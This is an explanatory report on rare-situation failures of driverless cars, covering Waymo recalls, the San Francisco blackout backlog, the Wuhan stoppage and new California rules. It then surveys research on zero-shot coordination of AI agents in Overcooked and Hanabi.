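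The rule of three gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence in that reply is. In its letter, the district counted 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the probability of two clean school weeks in a row would be only 5%. There were roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, so a clean record in Austin would put the rate below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, with 95% confidence. That is a tenth of the earlier rate. This assumes that Waymo drove as much near school buses as before and that every violation led to a citation. The estimate also slightly favors Waymo, because the clean period starts just after the last known failure. Still, it suggests that the cars improved, although months after the recall was supposed to have solved the problem.

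Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally too. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the Austin district, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 by Waymo during the school year. These totals don't show which group is more likely to pass a stopped bus, because nobody has published how often each encounters one.

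### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Navarro and Clayton (2026) in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*.

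Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, and puddles are far more common than floods. But a slow car can still lose control in deep water, so slowing down instead of stopping gives little protection there.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo changed its maps and stopped cars from driving where and when faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It also suspended service in San Antonio for weeks, which The Washington Times (2026) describes as Waymo's longest shutdown. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy. The interim measure makes a car less likely to reach a flooded road but doesn't change what it does there, so it depends on Waymo predicting where water will collect.

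### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction twice within six weeks. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The measures Waymo took after Phoenix were evidently not enough. Advance information about closures can keep a car out of a construction zone, but a car that enters one anyway still has to interpret the cones correctly.

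Seven cars made this mistake in one day, which is a small case of correlated failure. The San Francisco blackout in December 2025 affected far more cars at once.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

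It is uncertain whether this fix held. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, states that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after cars had entered closed sections. If those entries happened after June, the fix was inadequate, but if the department was reacting to the events of the spring, the ban doesn't show whether the fix worked.

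### The dispute over "edge cases"

Developers often call situations like these edge cases, which Entrepreneur describes as situations so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for them. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA objected to calling emergency scenes edge cases. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) said that such scenes are "not rare or extreme" and that a car that cannot handle them has a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a design that is inadequate for a situation even though no part has broken.

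The two sides are partly using different measures of rarity. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of emergency scene once in 100,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will see one about every eight years. If each of 4,000 robotaxis drives 150 miles a day, the fleet will see six a day. Waymo's fleet has also grown fivefold, so an event the company once saw occasionally can become routine without becoming more common per mile.

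The regulator has the stronger argument about preparation. Fires, ambulances and cones belong to the long tail, but developers know they exist and can gather examples of them, so they need not be out-of-distribution. The details vary. For example, an officer may wave traffic through a red light, or a hose may lie across the only open lane. A rule to stop when in doubt would not solve the problem, because a stopped car can block the ambulance.

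The letter named no companies and specified no penalties, according to *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026). Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). In the same month, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one had driven into an active emergency. But Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that regulators should rely on data from millions of miles and not overreact to single incidents.

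Both concerns can be right, because crash rates and performance at emergency scenes are different measures. NHTSA had already begun work on national performance standards and new safety guidance, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Later in July it announced that it was speeding up the standards, according to Streetsblog. The Streetsblog article argues that these should test unusual scenes directly, including what a car does when its confidence drops and what a remote helper may authorise. Such a test could reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in millions of uneventful miles, just as crowds and fireworks on the Fourth of July exposed problems that everyday traffic had not.

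### Training and testing on rare scenes

Developers can make up for some of the rarity by picking unusual scenes out of ordinary driving. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu and colleagues at Waymo published 4,021 recordings, totaling about 12 hours, of situations with a frequency below 0.03% in daily driving. At that frequency, 12 hours of rare scenes would correspond to at least 40,000 hours on the road. Human raters scored several possible paths through a scene, because a good driver might respond to an obstacle by slowing down or changing lanes. A driving policy does well if its path is close to one the raters scored highly.

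This gives a learning algorithm many more useful examples per hour, but the recorded traffic cannot react to the policy. If the policy brakes a second too late, the traffic still moves as it did when it was recorded. The test therefore cannot show how one error leads to another, which is the problem DAgger addresses.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model, a system that generates driving scenes and simulates how they change in response to what the car does. It builds on Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind, and produces both camera images and lidar data. In demonstrations, it generated scenes that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. Waymo did not publish measurements of how the model affects failures in real traffic.

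The flood in San Antonio came two months later, and the car there had already detected the water. More pictures of floods would help with recognition, but to teach the policy to stop, such a simulator would also have to show deep water carrying a car away. Scenes made by a generative model may look convincing but get the physics, or the behaviour of other drivers, wrong in the cases where there is little data to check them against.

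In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues trained simulated cars to create dangerous encounters for the vehicle under test. They removed uneventful stretches from the training data so that the learning algorithm could concentrate on the important moments. Their method made safety evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic.

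Developers correct the resulting estimate by giving less weight to crashes from encounters that the simulation makes more common. If an encounter happens once in a million miles on real roads and once in a hundred miles in the simulation, each crash it leads to counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is then right on average, provided the developers know the real frequency and the simulated drivers behave realistically. It cannot account for kinds of encounters that the simulation never produces.

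Targeted software updates have the most direct evidence from the road, and the results are mixed. The school bus update removed a known conflict between two rules, but a wrong answer from a remote agent could still send a car past a bus. In the construction zones, Waymo's first measures dealt with planned closures but left the cars vulnerable to a different arrangement of cones. An update can also break something that used to work, as the August 2025 release did. Before each release, developers can replay a library of past failures and routine situations, including encounters with stopped school buses. This takes far fewer miles than waiting for the same mistake to recur on the road, but it tests only the situations someone has thought to include.

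## The San Francisco blackout: a whole fleet in one rare event

A test that replays a past failure with one car cannot show what happens when hundreds of cars face the same problem at once. More than 800 Waymo robotaxis did so on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. The cars had a sensible rule for dark lights and crossed thousands of them. But they sent so many requests for human confirmation that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked streets, buses and an ambulance.

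### From the fire to the pause in service

The power cut began with a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E. About 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, lost electricity. Security Affairs' *Waymo suspends service after power outage hit San Francisco* puts the start at 1:09 p.m. and the peak about two hours later, although some traffic lights had gone dark by noon.

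Drivers should treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns, and Waymo's cars do the same. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

Waymo (2026) described the day to the state's Public Utilities Commission. It reported that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some of them back, only because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

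City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments, show trouble earlier than that. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. From about 3 p.m., dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive about it, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

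The streets took time to clear after Waymo suspended the service. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had let riders finish their trips, and its cars still had to park or return to their depots through jammed streets. At 8:24 p.m., Waymo's chief executive told Lurie that all the reported locations were clear. Rides resumed on Sunday, except where the power was still out.

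### What the figures count

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to say how many stoppages there had been. Three weeks later, the company released the figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area and had 1,593 stoppages there. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

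Some reports confuse the number of stoppages with the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in a summary that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is almost twice as many as were there. There were more than 1,500 stoppages, an average of nearly two per car.

The 1,593 figure is also a poor measure of how many cars were waiting for an answer at a dark signal. Waymo points out that it includes cars held up by congestion or by other drivers. On the other hand, it counts a three-minute stop the same as an hour-long one, and Waymo has kept the durations confidential. After over 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car manually, although some of those cars were parked out of the way.

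Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that they could handle such junctions, but dividing stoppages by crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stoppages happened away from dark signals and a car that waited ten minutes before crossing could be counted in both totals.

The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers this a serious undercount because staff had more urgent work than writing reports during the emergency. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, but the city found at least four.

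Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. That day the city's emergency number received about 40% more calls than usual, so the dispatchers had little time to spare.

### Why a safe rule for one car can stop a fleet

If each of 800 cars needed help 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, more than 20 would need it at once less than 0.01% of the time, so a staff of 20 would seem more than enough. This calculation fails in a power cut, when many cars need help for the same reason at the same time.

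The staff can quickly fall behind. In an invented example, a fleet crosses dark junctions 600 times an hour, and each request for confirmation takes two minutes to answer, so one person can answer 30 an hour. If the cars ask at 10% of crossings, they send 60 requests an hour, and two staff can just keep up. At 50%, they send 300, and the company needs ten staff. If it has only six, they can answer 180 an hour, so the backlog grows by 120 an hour. A car that joins the queue after one hour will wait 40 minutes.

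Each car still follows a rule that is reasonable for a car on its own, because sending a request causes little delay when the answer comes within seconds. During a blackout, the delay depends on how many other cars are sending requests, and the rule doesn't account for that.

Stopped cars also get in the way of others, which creates more requests. Let b be the number of cars waiting, and suppose that each of them causes one extra request an hour. The backlog then grows at a rate of 120 + b an hour, so after t hours it is

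b = 120(eᵗ − 1).

That gives about 206 waiting cars after one hour instead of 120, and about 767 after two hours instead of 240. A real backlog would level off sooner, because a stuck car does not reach the next dark junction. But it can still grow much faster than it would from the staff shortage alone.

Extra staff also help less once the queue has formed. In the example, ignoring the requests that blocked cars add, ten people would have prevented the backlog, but they could only keep a backlog of 120 from growing. Clearing it within an hour would take 14 people, or the original six if the company could get the cars to ask at only 10% of crossings again.

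Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all of them had been on duty and working only on the blackout, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars to look after. But they also served Waymo's other cities, and the company declined to tell San Francisco's Board of Supervisors how many remote staff it has per car on the road. Outsiders therefore can't work out how close to its limit the system normally runs.

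### Software, staffing and the fleet as a whole

Waymo says a sudden concentration of requests created a backlog, which fits the timing and the 7,000 successful crossings. Its description of the outage as a "novel challenge" is less convincing, because dark signals were familiar and Waymo conceded that it had to adapt the confirmation checks to the size its fleet had reached. The hotline had also failed before. SFMTA says dispatchers made five calls, totaling 38 minutes, during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response. The mayor's office had to text Waymo that time, too, before the company dealt with the problem.

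Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

The case for an earlier pause is strong, because Waymo knew by 3 p.m. that the outage had reached its own depots and kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after requests surged. But Waymo also had reasons to hesitate. The Voice of San Francisco reports that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and a pause would have left people without rides when at least one train station had closed.

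Koopman separates software from management too sharply, because software determines how often a car asks for confirmation. In the invented example, having cars ask at 10% of crossings instead of 50% has the same effect as hiring eight more people.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that the companies' systems treat each car as independent and prioritize requests poorly when there are too many. Suppose five cars are lined up at a dark junction. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend two minutes on the fourth car, which cannot move until the first three have gone. By then the staff's answer may be out of date, and the car may have to send another request. Starting with the front car would free the others sooner.

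Smith presented this as speculation, and Waymo has not published the order in which it answered requests. But a quarter of the city's 42 incidents involved several driverless cars, and one resident told Fortune that he saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since introduced a system for prioritising problems, which suggests that its earlier arrangements were inadequate. Smith's explanation is compatible with Koopman's and goes further, because even a larger staff would waste effort handling a traffic jam one car at a time.

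Smith also objects to what the cars did while they waited. A car that needs help could pull over, or keep moving slowly if that is safe. A car that stops in a traffic lane avoids an immediate mistake but blocks the traffic behind it.

### The Fourth of July and the stoppage in Wuhan

On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again, after a fireworks show that drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. Dozens of cars stalled in the traffic and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED reports that more than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. Entrepreneur adds that some people spent over three hours behind the robotaxis and that at least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of those cars caught fire.

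Driving over a lit firework is an error of judgement that a car could also make on an empty street. The flat batteries were mainly a capacity problem. Waymo said the cars ran out of charge while stuck in heavy traffic. Sending fewer cars to the waterfront, or sending them with more charge, would have helped even if they drove the same way. Waymo was not the only cause of the gridlock, since the crowds were enormous and KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* describes criticism of the city's planning. But the date of the fireworks, unlike that of the power cut, was known in advance.

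In Wuhan, China, the fault seems to have been in a system the cars shared. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of the road. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, some on elevated roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

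Police blamed a "system failure" but did not identify the system, and reported no injuries. GDN Online reported that some passengers could open the doors but hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

In the San Francisco blackout, the cars recognised the dark signals and usually crossed them. The disruption came mostly from having too few staff to answer the cars' requests, and more staff might have prevented much of it. Extra staff would not have helped in Wuhan if the fault there cut the cars off from their operator. A fleet also needs some protection against losing its connection, such as cars that can pull over safely without outside contact.

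### Outage warnings and emergency rules

Waymo's main remedy is to tell the cars about a regional power cut. A Waymo product director explained at a city hearing that a manager marks the affected area, and cars inside it can then cross dark junctions without asking remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This reduces the requests that cause the backlog. The company has also set up an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond earlier.

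Both changes make sense, but the only evidence for them so far is Waymo's description of how they work. A proper test would compare the number of requests and the waiting times in another large outage with those in December. Fewer checks could also mean more mistakes. During the December blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. Human checks can also fail. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer had sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

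California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. The parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what is happening around the car. The 53-minute call would have clearly violated this rule.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency crews, not to requests from the cars. A company could answer every call on time and still have hundreds of cars waiting for a response.

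Local officials can also geofence an emergency area, which makes it off limits to driverless cars. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This should work well around a single burning building, but in a citywide jam a car may receive the instruction and have no way out. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. on 20 December, the city sent messages to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:53 p.m., a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a Waymo car removed.

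The Fourth of July gridlock happened three days after these rules took effect, so the rules don't prevent a fleet from getting stuck. We can't tell from the gridlock whether Waymo answered the emergency services on time.

The rules will at least produce better records. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. They must also report how long the stop lasted and whether several of their cars were involved. These reports would still miss most of the blackout's stoppages, because over 96% of them ended without anyone taking over the car.

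The DMV can now restrict part of a company's service, for example by limiting the number of cars or the weather they may drive in, instead of suspending its whole permit. The freeway ban of November 2026 was one such restriction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban followed new incursions into construction zones despite Waymo's earlier fixes.

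In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would extend some of California's approach to the whole country. The bill would require emergency plans and a 24-hour hotline, give officials a way to geofence an area, and have the federal vehicle safety regulator write national emergency standards. As announced, it had no extra money for the public agencies that would need training, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*.

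Waymo has become quicker to take cars off the road. In mid-November 2026, several of its robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams before it paused service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Less than a week later, it announced a pause across the Bay Area ahead of a forecast storm (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing early is close to what Koopman had recommended, and it avoids having to clear a fleet from streets that are already blocked, but it leaves people without a service they may need in bad weather.

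An earthquake would give no such notice, and it could cut power and communications while damaging roads. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal vehicle safety regulator, calls for backup remote staff. SFMTA wants companies to rehearse their emergency plans with city agencies and update them as their fleets grow. A useful rehearsal would include far more requests than the remote staff can answer and a period when the cars cannot reach them.

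## Overcooked and Hanabi: cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

The robotaxis that blocked one another in San Francisco all ran the same company's software. Other agents have to work with people or with partners that somebody else trained. Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without first practicing together or agreeing on a joint policy. Researchers study it mostly in the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, where a team can play very well while its members play badly with anyone else.

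### How the games work

In the research version of Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. Each can move, wait or interact with whatever is in front of them. In the basic recipe, they put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, pour it onto a plate and carry it to the serving counter. The pair earns 20 points for every soup it delivers before time runs out. Most studies use the same five kitchens, or layouts. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central counter in a corridor one cell wide, so they block each other if they walk in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, and neither can make a soup alone.

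Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds one pile per colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card, up to 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The third misplayed card ends the game. Because hints are scarce, experienced players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. "This card is red" may mean "play it now" in one group and "don't throw it away" in another.

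### Self-play and cross-play scores

Let S(π, π′) be the expected team score when policy π plays with policy π′. To measure coordination, researchers train n agents by the same method, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the actions an agent happens to try first. The self-play score averages over agents paired with their own copies:

SP = (1/n) Σᵢ S(πᵢ, πᵢ).

The cross-play score averages over agents from different training runs:

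XP = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ S(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Self-play and cross-play scores can differ widely in Coordination Ring. Suppose that cooks who walk in the same direction deliver ten soups, for 200 points, and cooks who walk in opposite directions deliver none. Every agent gets a perfect self-play score of 200 with its copy. If two training runs settle on different directions, their cross-play score is 0. If ten runs split evenly between the directions, each agent shares its direction with four of the nine others, so the average cross-play score is 4/9 of 200, or about 89, although each pair scores either 200 or 0.

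Such splits do occur in training. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents by self-play. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some agents carried their onion clockwise and others anticlockwise.

When a task allows more conventions, agents trained separately are less likely to learn the same one. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used a game in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each go to a different one of four destinations. They can divide the destinations in 24 ways. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

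Agents can score similarly in self-play and cross-play and still perform poorly. In Forced Coordination, agents trained with a deliberately varied set of partners scored only 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play.

### Other-Play and off-belief learning

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play in 2020 to stop agents from relying on arbitrary symmetries. If every red card in Hanabi became blue and every blue card red, the game would be the same. A convention that gives red a special meaning is therefore arbitrary, and a stranger is as likely to have given that meaning to blue. Other-Play looks for the policy π that maximises

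E S(π, φ(π)),

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from those that leave the game unchanged, and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels swapped. In each training game:

1. The training program picks a relabelling, such as red for blue.
2. One player sees the game as it is. The other sees the relabelled game, and the program translates its actions back.
3. The policy learns from the score they earn together.

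Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. Other-Play treats the nine levers as interchangeable, so choosing any of them has the same expected reward of 0.11 during training. Every agent trained this way therefore learns to pull the tenth lever.

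The method requires the designers to know the symmetries. It also can't help agents choose between conventions that aren't related by a symmetry. In a lopsided kitchen, for example, swapping labels does not turn walking clockwise into walking anticlockwise.

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. The agent treats the past as if everyone had been following a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. But it plans for a future in which everyone follows the new policy π₁. At each turn, π₁ maximises

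E[V(h)], with h drawn from B(h | o).

Here o is what the agent has observed, and h is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. B gives the probability of each history, assuming all earlier actions came from π₀, and V is the expected score from that point on if everyone follows π₁.

Suppose a partner hints that one of the agent's cards is red, and 30% of the possible red cards are playable. The rules guarantee that the card is red. If the agent assumes its partner acts at random, it keeps its estimate at 30%, because such a partner would be equally likely to give the hint whether or not the card was playable. An agent trained in self-play with copies that hint only at playable cards would estimate 100% and play the card. It would often be wrong with a partner who hints for other reasons.

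Designers can then repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀. Agents at the next level can assume that partners had sensible reasons for their actions, so richer conventions develop from the literal meaning of hints. Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ leads to a single policy, so separate training runs should agree. However, the agent disregards meaning that a partner intended. Experienced Hanabi players use conventions, so an agent that takes their hints literally will miss part of the message.

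### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play, proposed by DJ Strouse and colleagues in 2021, exposes an agent to many conventions instead of trying to remove them:

1. Train several agents by self-play with different random seeds.
2. Keep copies of each from early, middle and late in its training. The early ones are clumsy.
3. Freeze all these copies and train a new agent with partners drawn from them.

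The new agent maximises its expected score, E S(π, πₚ), with a partner πₚ drawn at random from this population. The clumsy versions matter because people also hesitate, take the wrong item and stand in the way. In Kang and colleagues' tests on Coordination Ring, Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score from 41 to 166 but lowered the self-play score, where the agent plays with a copy of itself, from 287 to 159.

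Cross-Environment Cooperation, which Kunal Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, still uses self-play but varies the kitchen layout. A program generates layouts by moving the onions, pots and serving counter, and the agent learns to maximise its expected score with a copy of itself, E S(π, π; m), where m is a random layout. A fixed route that works in one kitchen fails in most others, so the agent needs more general habits.

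Jha and colleagues also tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, but standard networks did not perform well. Zhang and colleagues made the combination work with Cross-Environment Co-Play. Partners first learn by self-play across generated kitchens. The researchers used six of these partners, along with their early, middle and late versions, and held out two more for testing. A new agent then trains with the frozen partners, also across generated kitchens, to maximise E S(π, πₚ; m), where the partner p and the kitchen m are random.

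The agent also has to predict what will happen next. Its network condenses everything it has observed in the game into a list of numbers, z. From z and the agent's own action a, another part of the network predicts the next state s′. The prediction loss is

L = −log p(s′ | z, a),

and training maximises the expected score minus λL, where λ sets how much prediction counts. If the network gave the true next state a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it would be 2.3. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the network predicts well only if z contains information about the partner. Without the prediction task, cross-play scores dropped clearly.

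Zhang and colleagues could estimate from z whether a partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the estimate improved as the game went on. The agents also acted on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, an agent holding an onion could add it to a pot with two onions or a nearer pot with one. With a skilled partner, the agent used the nearer pot, since the partner would probably bring the last onion. With a beginner, it tended to finish the fuller pot, which guaranteed at least one soup.

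Neither cross-environment method trained on the five original kitchens. The single-kitchen methods trained on each of these kitchens separately, but Cross-Environment Co-Play still had the highest average cross-play score. On another 100 generated kitchens that no method had trained on, the single-kitchen methods failed, and Co-Play again did better than Cross-Environment Cooperation.

Co-Play agents also scored highest when paired with people. Each of 73 participants played a short game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Participants rated the Co-Play agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way than the others. This is strong evidence for the method, since four of the five other kinds had the advantage of training in those kitchens. But the study covered only two kitchens and games of 200 moves.

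More varied partners do not seem to explain the advantage. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each training population acted in the same situation, with 0 meaning that they all acted alike. The Co-Play population scored 0.30, about the same as the Fictitious Co-Play population, while a method designed to produce diverse partners scored 0.43. The Co-Play partners also had experience of many kitchens.

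A simpler foraging game separates the effect of a new partner from the effect of a new place. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and get a reward only if both go to the same goal and stay there. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of familiar and new partners with familiar and new goal positions. Plain self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new positions, but its score fell with a new partner. When both were new, it got about half the score of Co-Play. Training in many places had taught the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents to reach either goal, but each had developed its own way of choosing between them.

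### Unfamiliar states that look like coordination failures

Two agents can get a low cross-play score even when their conventions don't conflict. An unfamiliar partner might leave an onion on a counter where the agent's copies never put one. The agent may then do something senseless because it has never seen that situation, even though the right thing to do with the onion is obvious. One unfamiliar state can then lead to others, as with the imitation learners in Ross and colleagues' work.

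Tobias Gessler and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 when they introduced OvercookedV2. They expanded the agents' self-play training to include states that an unfamiliar partner might cause, and independently trained agents then worked together successfully in the original game. They concluded that most failures there came from self-play covering too few states. OvercookedV2 is meant to require real coordination. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, the required recipe changes, and a wrong delivery loses points, so a cook who knows the recipe may need to communicate it to one who does not.

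One way to tell the two causes apart is to take a state from a failed game and let the agent continue from there with a copy of itself. If the copies can't recover either, the state is the problem. If they finish easily but the agent fails from the same state with the stranger, the cause is more likely a conflict between the two partners' habits. The stranger should also be able to finish with a copy of itself, since otherwise it may just be a weak player.

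The foraging results suggest that Gessler and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover every game. The agents trained across many goal positions could handle new positions with a familiar partner but had trouble with a new one, even though a new partner can create few strange states on a small grid with two agents and two goals.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ICRL4AHT, a large test that uses OvercookedV2. It tests agents meant to adapt in context, which means that a network takes the record of its recent games with a partner as input and adjusts its play without further training. The agents learned from games with 80 partners, all trained by reinforcement learning. They then played with partners that followed hand-written rules, first in familiar kitchens and then in new ones.

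Neither method did much better than a cook that acted at random. In familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged 7.4, the same as the random cook. In new kitchens, the two methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, and the random cook averaged 8.0. Scores did not rise from game to game, so the agents showed almost no sign of learning about their partner. Giving the agents a longer record or showing them the partner's actions did not help consistently.

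Even these averages overstate how well the agents cooperate, because the most capable of the four kinds of partner can do nearly all the work alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, even the random cook scored 35 to 40 points with that partner. Excluding it lowers Algorithm Distillation's average in familiar kitchens from 8.1 to about 1.7, and the random cook's from 7.4 to 1.3. In one new kitchen, the random cook scored 17.9 with the capable partner, while the two trained agents scored only 3.3 and 2.3, presumably because they got in the partner's way.

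Tests with new partners in familiar kitchens show that a change of partner alone is enough to make these agents fail. The tests do not show whether the cause is unfamiliar conventions or unfamiliar states, because new partners also create new states. ICRL4AHT does not isolate the effect of the kitchen either, since the agents in new kitchens also had new partners. Isolating that effect would require testing agents with familiar partners in new kitchens. Zhang and colleagues included the equivalent combination in the foraging game.

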